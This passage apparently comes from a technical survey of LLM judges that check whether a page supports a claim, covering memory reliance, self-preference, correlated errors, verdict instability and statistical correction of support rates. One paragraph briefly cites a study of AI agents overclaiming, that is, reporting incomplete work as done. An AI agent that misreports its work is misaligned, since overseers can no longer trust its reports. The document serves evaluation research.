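Deleting evidence tests for false acceptances. To find the opposite error, researchers have to give the judge a text that conflicts with what it knows. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models repeatedly, without evidence, whether claims were true. If a model always gave the same answer about a claim, they counted it as confident and then showed it evidence for the opposite answer. This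 evidence was genuine if the model had been wrong. If the model had been right, it was a text that GPT-4o had altered to be false.

A third test gave the models true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that they had all initially gotten wrong, along with the sources Wikipedia cites for them. The table shows how often each model's new verdict followed the evidence. The first two columns cover only claims the model had been confident about.

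| Model | Was right, saw altered evidence | Was wrong, saw genuine evidence | Recent events, genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 41% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 51% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49% | 30% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% | 97% |

Sun and colleagues want a model to resist false evidence and accept true evidence, which makes sense for a fact-checker. A support judge should follow the page whether its evidence is true or false. DeepSeek-V3 had the best overall score in their study, and it kept its own answer 72% of the time when the altered evidence contradicted that answer. A model chosen for its skill at fact-checking could therefore be a poor judge of support.

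The same problem affects their finding that larger versions of Llama 3, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, score better overall. Models earn part of that score by resisting the evidence, so the improvement doesn't show that larger models stick more closely to a page.

These rates probably overstate how often a well-instructed support judge would ignore the page, because the prompt allowed the models to use their internal knowledge. Some of the genuine evidence may also have been unclear or incomplete. Llama's 97% on recent events is hard to interpret because all those claims were true, so a model that accepted every claim would score 100%.

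*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner task, in which thirteen models graded answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The researchers replaced the reference with a wrong one and wrote an answer that matched it, so a judge that followed the reference would mark the matching answer correct and the true answer incorrect. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type.

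| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The largest drops came from judges rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. The judge's memory seems to be the cause, since the drop nearly vanished when the new reference agreed with what the judge would have answered. The drop was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. But random replacements are often absurd and may look like mistakes in the data. GPT-4o lost 22 points on the science questions when the wrong references were plausible, compared with 49 when they were random.

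Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. A more direct instruction reduced its loss with random references from 49 to 34 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. Step-by-step reasoning seems to give an older model more chances to use knowledge from its training. The version of Qwen3 trained to reason, however, did much better than the version without reasoning.

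### Whether the results apply to frontier models

Deng and colleagues tested open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters and two inexpensive models from OpenAI and Google, none of them a frontier model. GPT-5 lost under 3 points in every comparison by Lee and colleagues, which suggests that stronger models rely on memory much less. But Lee and colleagues had models grade a short answer against a reference, which is easier than searching a page for a fact, and they don't claim that their results apply to other tasks.

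When Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 passages found by simple word matching, its accuracy on the 63 AVeriTeC claims fell from 81.0% without evidence to 38.1%. They attribute the drop to poor search results. It also means that the model abandoned many answers it could give from memory, as a support judge should when the passages don't settle the claim. On 55 claims about climate change, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 60.0%. Both samples are small, so these results are only a hint, and neither shows how often the model would accept a true claim that a page on the right subject doesn't mention.

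*Is this Citation on Point?* comes closer to that situation. It takes citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and changes only the page number, so the model reads a different page of the same case. GPT-5 missed 44% of these errors in court opinions and 23% in briefs. In one example, the passage quotes a rule that courts must analyze statements in context, but the substituted page is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed a sentence about context to the page, which contains no such sentence.

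About two thirds of the GPT-5 errors examined involved an invented statement of this kind. The paper attributes the errors mainly to topic matching. GPT-5 may also have been recalling another page of the same published opinion, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. In either case, the judge's explanation isn't a reliable description of the page.

### Requiring a quotation

A quotation is easier to check than an explanation. If the judge has to copy the passage that supports the claim, a program can search for that passage in the page's text. When the passage isn't there, the program can run the judge again or send the claim and the page to a person.

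Asking the model to do the checking itself is less reliable. *Is this Citation on Point?* also tested a prompt that told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to claim that the page "expressly states" something unless it does. With this prompt, GPT-5 caught 69% of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 56%, but it also rejected 17% of good citations, up from 12%. All the other models also caught more errors and rejected more good citations. A simple text search is often the cheaper solution, because the quoted words were missing from the page in 92% of the errors that GPT-5 missed in passages containing a quotation.

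The search should ignore differences that don't affect the meaning. In their study of answers based on medical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues accepted an exact match, a match after correcting for capitals, symbols and formatting, or a quotation shortened with an ellipsis in the middle. Eleven of the 14 models attached a verified quotation to at least 90% of their claims, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for only 57%.

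A real quotation may still fail to support the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them and partially supported most of the rest. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The model usually had the evidence but quoted too little of it. A judge could make the same mistake, so it should be able to quote several passages, especially for claims that combine facts from different parts of a page.

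These figures describe models that write answers, not judges. They show that the string match is practical, but they don't measure how many false acceptances it would prevent. The match would catch a judge that invents a passage to justify what it remembers, but would miss one that quotes a real, irrelevant sentence, as Llama did when it kept its verdict on Queen after the supporting sentence was removed. A second call given only the claim and the verified quotations could catch some of these cases, although it might reject good citations whose meaning depends on the surrounding text.

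Automatic rules can also lower accuracy if they overrule the judge too readily. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, rules requiring a confident supporting passage and full coverage of the claim lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six points, to 65.0%. Those rules are stricter than a string match, but the result is a reason to review quotations that fail the match before counting them as unsupported.

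Quotation checks are useful for human writing too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes how an author checked a draft by requiring every claim with a number to have a matching quotation from its source. Five of the 15 claims failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence.

### Altering facts and removing pages

Before using a judge, a user can test whether it relies on memory by changing a fact everywhere it appears on a page. For example, if the user changes the city where Queen formed from London to Leeds, the judge should fail the claim that the band formed in London and pass the claim that it formed in Leeds. A judge that passes the first claim or fails the second is probably using memory. The changes should be plausible, since the judge may treat an absurd one as a mistake. Lee and colleagues measured this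 kind of error in grading answers, and Sun and colleagues in fact-checking, but a support judge needs its own test with the prompt it will use.

Removing the whole page is a simpler test but reveals less. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) gave two small models 64 claims from each of three datasets, without evidence, and told them to answer from the evidence only. Qwen3 8B answered "not enough information" every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer or an invalid one in all but one case.

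This is the same Llama model that kept more than half of its initial accuracy on FEVER after Deng and colleagues deleted the sentences it had cited. The prompts differed, and some supporting sentences may have remained, but the contrast suggests that an empty page is too easy a test, because a model can detect an empty page more easily than a page on the right subject that lacks only the crucial fact.

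A better test of whether the judge relies on memory keeps the page but removes every sentence that supports the claim, with a person checking that none remain. Pages that never supported their claims can provide further evidence. The user first asks the judge whether each claim is true, without showing it the page. The user then shows it the pages and compares how often it wrongly accepts the claims it called true with how often it wrongly accepts those it called false. If it wrongly accepts 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, memory is a likely cause of the difference, provided that the pages in both groups are about equally close to supporting their claims.

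## Preference for familiar text, shared errors and unstable verdicts

A judge that ignores what it remembers about a claim can still be swayed by something other than what the page says. Researchers have found many such biases in model judges, mostly in experiments where the judge picks the better of two answers. Some of these biases can't affect a yes-or-no verdict on one claim and one page, and for others the evidence is indirect.

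### Which biases can affect a single verdict

The best-known bias is a preference for the answer shown first. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare the same answers in both orders, and swapping the order changed the winner 55.4% of the time. This bias doesn't apply when a judge checks whether a page supports a single claim, because it isn't comparing answers.

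Position could still matter within the page, because a judge may find a supporting sentence at the top more reliably than one in the middle of 6,000 words. Experiments that swap the order of two answers don't measure this effect. A user can test for it by moving the supporting passage to the start, middle and end of the same page and comparing the judge's sensitivity at each position.

Evidence of length effects also comes from comparisons of answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. A longer claim usually contains more facts for the page to support, so a good judge should reject long claims more often. Testing for length bias would therefore require padding claims with words that add no facts.

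A website's prestige could make a judge more lenient. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes research in which models read two conflicting documents and favored an institutional source over an individual or social media, until the other source's claim appeared several times. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 answered only 50.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly when they included a line saying that experts recommended a particular option. Both results concern which answer a model chooses, not how it judges whether a page supports a claim. Leaving the site's name and address out of the prompt is an easy precaution, unless the claim mentions them.

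The evidence on confident tone is similar. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models weighed claims from several sources. Adding a method and statistics to the weakest source made it the most influential, and impossible statistics had nearly the same effect. A support judge might likewise accept a claim worded more confidently than the page, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Separating favoritism from real quality

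A preference for text from the judge's own model family could distort a benchmark more seriously, because benchmarks often score systems from the company that made the judge. This preference is hard to measure because, if GPT-4o passes more of its own citations than of Llama's, the reason may be that its citations are better.

A method from August 2025 deals with this by including human scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit this equation to the scores that judges gave to answers:

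judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

Here a covers the judge's general leniency and differences between the scoring criteria, b measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is self-preference, and λ is the preference for other models in the family. In the paper's illustration, a is zero, b is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

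Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and rated one another's answers on six criteria. Three people also rated each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, though about as large as the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

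Faithfulness to the given text is the criterion closest to support. Mistral Large favored its own answers more on this criterion than on the others, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers especially harshly. But the human ratings of faithfulness are a weak reference. Agreement between raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15), partly because nearly all the answers scored high. The researchers acknowledge that their method can count a real difference in quality as bias if people miss that difference.

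The September 2026 study by Awuni and colleagues used one judge from each of four families of open models. Every judge compared answers from every pair of families, which gave 9,312 judgments. All the judges saw the same answers, so the researchers could change only the judge. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counted as half. The middle column is calculated from the first, since each judge's win rates average 50%.

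| Family | Its win rate with its own family's judge | Other families' win rate with that judge | Its win rate with the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The first and last columns give a better measure of family preference than the first two, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. By that measure, the Qwen and Yi judges each favor their own family by 7.6 points, the Llama judge by 3.4 and the Gemma judge by 8.4. Comparing the first two columns would make the Qwen judge look very biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge look fair. The 2025 study found no family preference in Llama, but it used older Llama models and asked for ratings instead of comparisons.

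The crossed study also suggests that judges may prefer text from their own family because it is more familiar to them. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token from its own family as to a token from another family. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because predictable text may also be better.

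A short factual claim reveals less of its writer's style than a full answer does, so self-preference may affect support verdicts less. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that carried no trace of writing style, and self-preference disappeared. It returned when the researchers labeled a set as the judge's own work, whether or not it was. A prompt for a support judge should therefore not name the system that wrote the claim.

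The web page itself can also be familiar text, since models now write many pages. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rate passages written by people and by models. Both favored model-written passages when rating general quality. When rating how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference, but Llama 2 still favored model-written ones. A newer or stronger judge may not solve the problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 2026) tested 20 models on answers of about equal quality and found that more capable models were often no less biased.

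### Family preference in yes-or-no verdicts

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies the task closest to judging whether a page supports a claim. Judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether answers met requirements that a program could verify, such as text containing no commas or code passing a test. For requirements that an answer failed, the researchers measured how often the judge said it had passed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated model families.

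On writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and its own mistakes may also be harder to spot. When the researchers compared code within four groups of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three.

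That comparison averages difficulty over all the judges, so it can't rule out errors that are hard for GPT-5 in particular to detect. A model that misunderstood a task when writing the code may misunderstand it again when checking the code. Similarly, a model that misreads a table when writing a claim could misread it again when judging the citation and pass its own error, even without any preference for its own style. Hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent this.

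To measure whether judges favor claims written by models from their own family, researchers could have models from several families write claims from the same pages. People who don't know which model wrote each claim would label whether the page supports it, and one judge from each family would then assess every pair of claim and page. The table shows invented false-acceptance rates for such a test.

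| | Unsupported claims by family A | Unsupported claims by other families |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 18% | 12% |
| Judges from other families | 11% | 9% |

Family A's judge accepts more unsupported claims from every family, and every judge misses slightly more of family A's unsupported claims. After accounting for both differences, the family effect is (18 − 12) − (11 − 9) = 4 points. Detecting an effect of this size reliably would take roughly 1,000 to 1,500 unsupported claims per family, which are expensive to collect when most citations are good. It is cheaper to create them by taking supported claims and deleting the supporting sentences from the pages. This test would reveal a preference for familiar wording but not repeated misreadings, because the original claims were right.

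### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

Using a judge from another model family, or several judges, can be a safeguard, but combining judges helps less when they make the same errors. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, like the hypothetical judge in the first section, and 800 of 1,000 pairs are supported. If their errors were independent, all three would accept about 583 supported pairs and 2 unsupported ones, so 0.3% of unanimous acceptances would be wrong. If they always made the same errors, they would accept 720 supported pairs and 40 unsupported ones, and 5.3% would be wrong. A majority vote would reduce the share of unsupported pairs accepted from 20% to about 10% in the first case and change nothing in the second.

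Real judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from an entailment dataset, in which 100 people had labeled each item. The average correlation between two judges' errors, written φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

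Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On a second entailment dataset, the vote was right on 77.7% of items, and the best judge on 84.2%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items in the first dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that this figure would be about 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent.

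Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for support judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that differ from the majority's. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Labels drafted by a panel of models, as in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues, may also contain shared errors.

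A panel is more useful against favoritism. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote, self-preference fell but didn't disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The judges should probably work separately. In Wang, Lou and colleagues' experiment with the misleading expert recommendation, Kimi-K2.5 answered 82.0% of questions correctly on its own, but only 50.0% after reading the reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B, which had scored 66.5%.

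### Asking the same judge again

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. How often this happens depends largely on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Verdicts can still vary at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had judges repeat comparisons between answers with the model version fixed and the temperature set to 0. The share of verdicts that varied ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

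Judging whether a page supports a claim is more like judging one text at a time than comparing texts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge eight times whether each of 774 agents had admitted that its work was incomplete. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. Another judge, tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), gave the same verdict twice on only 71 of 82 items. The same paper tested a cheaper model that returns a probability. That model's verdict changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

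Rewording the question usually changes more verdicts than repeating it word for word. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 judges whether each of 250 statements was true, using prompts such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judges had no page to read, so this didn't test whether a page supports a claim, but the yes-or-no format is the same. The table shows how often seven of the judges gave the same verdict both times.

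| Judge | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 100% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% |
| Mistral Small | 93.0% | 81.6% |

Llama 3 8B almost never changed its verdict when the same prompt was repeated, but a harmless rewording changed more than a tenth of its verdicts, so repeating a prompt isn't enough to test whether verdicts are stable. On average, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 points for these yes-or-no questions and by 18.1 points when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, which is a reason to prefer labels to scores.

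An overall score can stay stable while individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under different instructions. The share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge was told to put accuracy first than when it was just rerun, yet the overall score barely moved. These changes matter much more for a filter that deletes individual citations than for a benchmark average.

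Taking the majority of several verdicts removes some of the randomness but costs more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI judges on comparisons of answers and found that it took 11 verdicts on average for the majority to match the result of 50 verdicts with 95% probability. At the Haiku 5.5 prices given earlier, one verdict with 1,000 output tokens on each of 10,000 pairs costs $13. Eleven verdicts on each pair would cost $143, or about $73 with each page cached. For Fable 5.2, the cost would rise from $1,040 to $11,440, or $5,840 with caching.

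It is cheaper to judge every pair twice and ask nine more times only when the two verdicts differ. For a judge as consistent as Claude Opus 4.8 was in the test with 774 agents, the two verdicts would differ on less than 5% of pairs, so the average would be about 2.4 verdicts per pair.

If a single verdict matches the majority 97.7% of the time, majority voting can raise accuracy by at most 2.3 points, even if the judge is wrong on 15% of pairs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". A second verdict is more useful for finding borderline pairs, which a person can then check.

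## Correcting a measured support rate and limiting missed errors

Labeling a sample of pairs of claims and pages by hand makes it possible to estimate how often the judge accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones. A short calculation can then correct the measured support rate for these errors. The same labels can be used to choose a filter's threshold so that few unsupported citations get past it.

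### Working back from the pass rate

As shown earlier, if x is the true share of supported pairs, then

pass rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Solving for x gives the corrected rate:

x = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hypothetical judge from the first section has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and it passes 76% of pairs. The corrected rate is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80, which is the true share. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in epidemiology in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If they add up to 1, the judge passes supported and unsupported pairs equally often, so the pass rate does not depend on x.

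The correction can change the result substantially when the outcome is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%. At those values, the formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%. The paper publishes the raw and corrected rates side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes them. The same problem arises in an audit of good citations, because a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of supported pairs will mark 5% of citations as unsupported even if all of them are supported.

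### How many labels the correction needs

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + x² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)

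Here p is the pass rate, n is the number of pairs that only the judge has assessed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported pairs in the calibration set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose the hypothetical judge assesses 10,000 pairs, and people label another 100 and find 80 supported and 20 unsupported. The corrected rate is 80%, give or take 9 points. Running the judge on a million pairs would barely narrow that interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels.

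With only 20 unsupported pairs, a specificity estimate of 0.80 is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. The table shows how slowly this uncertainty shrinks as unsupported pairs are added. The last two columns give the number of randomly chosen pairs that people would have to label to find each number of unsupported pairs.

| Unsupported pairs labeled | Margin on a specificity of 0.80 | Labels needed if 20% are unsupported | Labels needed if 5% are unsupported |
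|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±17 points | 100 | 400 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 250 | 1,000 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 500 | 2,000 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 1,000 | 4,000 |

At four minutes per pair, 2,000 labels would take one person about 130 hours.

Uncertainty in specificity affects the corrected rate less when most pairs are supported. In the example with 100 labels, 17 points of uncertainty in specificity move the corrected rate by about 5 points, while 7 points of uncertainty in sensitivity move it by more than 7, because sensitivity applies to the 80% of pairs that are supported.

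Lee and colleagues use this to decide which labels to collect. Their method starts with a pilot of about ten pairs of each kind and then aims for

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)] × m₁

For the hypothetical judge, this divides 200 labels into about 62 unsupported pairs and 138 supported ones. A random sample would contain about 40 unsupported pairs and 160 supported ones and give nearly the same precision, so the method helps little here. It is also hard to apply to citations, since nobody knows whether a pair is supported until someone labels it.

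Labeling equal numbers of pairs that the judge passed and failed distorts the error rates, because the sample contains a larger share of rejections than the judge normally makes. With 100 pairs of each kind, the hypothetical judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.93, and the "corrected" rate would be 103%. Weighting each labeled pair in proportion to how common its verdict is in the full set removes the distortion.

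Lee and colleagues mention that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide, but their example is unusually favorable. It has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a pass rate of 0.3, so the corrected rate is zero, and the method narrows the interval by cutting off the part below zero. With a pass rate of 0.7 instead, the same formula gives an interval about 0.17 wide.

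Very small calibration sets can produce impossible corrected rates. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether titles recommended by four models existed in a given catalog. In the film test, only three of the human-labeled titles were missing from the catalog, and after correction three of the four models had a negative rate of invented films. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% means the calibration set is too small or doesn't match the pairs under study, and rounding the rate to the nearest possible value hides the problem.

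### When the error rates come from another system

More labels won't help if they come from the wrong pairs. Suppose people measure the hypothetical judge on one system's citations, and an auditor then uses it on a second system whose mistakes are subtler. The judge's sensitivity is still 0.90, but its specificity drops from 0.80 to 0.50. If 80% of the second system's pairs are supported, the pass rate is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.82. The auditor still assumes a specificity of 0.80 and gets a corrected rate of (0.82 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.89. The correction therefore increases the overestimate from 2 points to 9.

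Error rates do vary this much between sets of citations. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five judges on the human-labeled datasets used in the LLM-AggreFact ranking. For both GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, sensitivity and specificity differed by more than 20 points on half of the 14 datasets. On one set of interview summaries, two judges had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo understated the share of unsupported claims by 12 points and a small MiniCheck model overstated it by 11.

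Copied wording seems to be part of the reason. The judges often accepted unsupported claims that shared many phrases with the source and rejected supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. A judge will therefore tend to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity on a system that copies from its pages than on one that rewrites them. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo overstated the share of unsupported claims by 7.3 points for small models but by 0.8 points for large ones. With fixed error rates, the overstatement should shrink as unsupported claims become more common. The small models probably made more unsupported claims, and if so, the judge's error rates must have differed between the two groups.

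Sharing one calibration set is especially risky when the aim is to compare two systems. If both corrections use the same sensitivity and specificity, the corrected gap is simply

gap in pass rates / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction widens the gap between the systems, including any part of it that comes from the judge's errors, but it can't change which system looks better.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison worse. Two judges read exam answers written by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The shared error rates came from Qwen's answers. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared to be 12.7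 points behind before correction and 33.0 points behind after the shared correction, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this confident error, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends checking whether sensitivity plus specificity differs between the systems. On biology, the difference was clear. On the mathematics questions, it wasn't statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. Finding no clear difference is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels.

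Reusing labels from an older version of the same system can also fail. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 software problems, using test results as the correct labels. Correcting the judges' verdicts on the new version with error rates from the old one raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted failed solutions more often when the solutions came from more capable agents, perhaps because they looked more convincing. Unsupported claims could likewise become harder to spot as research agents improve.

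Checking a citation is probably easier than judging code without running it or exam reasoning without the answer. The correction multiplies a mismatch in error rates by 1/0.70, or about 1.4, for the hypothetical judge, compared with 2.6 for Mistral Large on Qwen's biology answers. A mismatch should therefore cause a smaller error with a good citation judge, but the example at the start of this part shows that this error can still exceed the bias that the correction was meant to remove.

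### Adding the difference between people and the judge

There is a way to correct the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the pairs under study, and the analyst measures how far their rate differs from the judge's on that sample:

estimated rate = judge's pass rate on the unlabeled pairs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labeled pairs

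Support counts as 1 and its absence as 0. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) illustrate the reasoning in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* with simulated data in which people would accept 73.3% of answers. With 100 human labels, the interval for the rate runs from 65% to 82%. With 5,000 verdicts from a judge, the interval is much narrower, but it centers on 70% and almost excludes the true rate. The formula gets most of its precision from the judge's many verdicts and uses the human labels to remove the bias.

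For example, suppose people label 200 pairs and find 156 supported (78%), while the judge passes 146 of them (73%), a difference of 5 points. If the judge passes 76% of the other 10,000 pairs, adding the 5 points gives an estimated support rate of 81%.

The PPI++ refinement gives the judge less influence when its verdicts are less informative. It starts from the human rate and adds only a fraction of the gap between the judge's two pass rates. For the hypothetical judge, the best fraction is about 0.6, so the estimate becomes 78% + 0.6 × (76% − 73%) = 79.8%. With a useless judge, the fraction would be zero, and the estimate would equal the human rate.

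*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any method based on the same data. It is also equivalent to a calculation that is easy to do by hand. The analyst finds the share of supported pairs among those the judge passed and among those it failed, then weights each share by how often the judge gives that verdict overall. For the hypothetical judge, this gives 0.76 × 94.7% + 0.24 × 33.3% = 80%.

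The table applies their variance formulas to the hypothetical judge, with 200 random labels, 10,000 other pairs and a true rate of 80%.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Corrected with sensitivity and specificity | ±6.5 points |
| Human-minus-judge difference | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.2 points |

Correcting with sensitivity and specificity gives a wider interval here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compare these two options in general. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the correction is no better than human labels alone at any support rate. If both are 90%, it is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and many systems that cite well fall outside that range. PPI++ does better, but its advantage is modest, since people would need about 345 labels to reach the same margin without the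 judge.

The methods differ more when the judge is weaker. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's preferences between two chatbots' answers, with 10% of the comparisons labeled. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the plain difference, and 76 to 96 with sensitivity and specificity. Even the better methods may help little when comparing similar systems. In Li's study, adding the judges' verdicts to 80 labeled tasks narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

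Labels collected for the difference method can't be reused on a set with a different share of supported pairs. If an analyst measured the hypothetical judge's difference of 4 points on a set with 80% support and added it to the 34% pass rate of a set with 20% support, the result would be 38%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would correctly return 20%, provided the judge's error rates were the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula for this reason. But the studies by Fiedler and Li suggest that error rates often change when the system does, so it looks safer to label a fresh random sample from each system and analyze it with PPI++. Even then, the estimate can be far off. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

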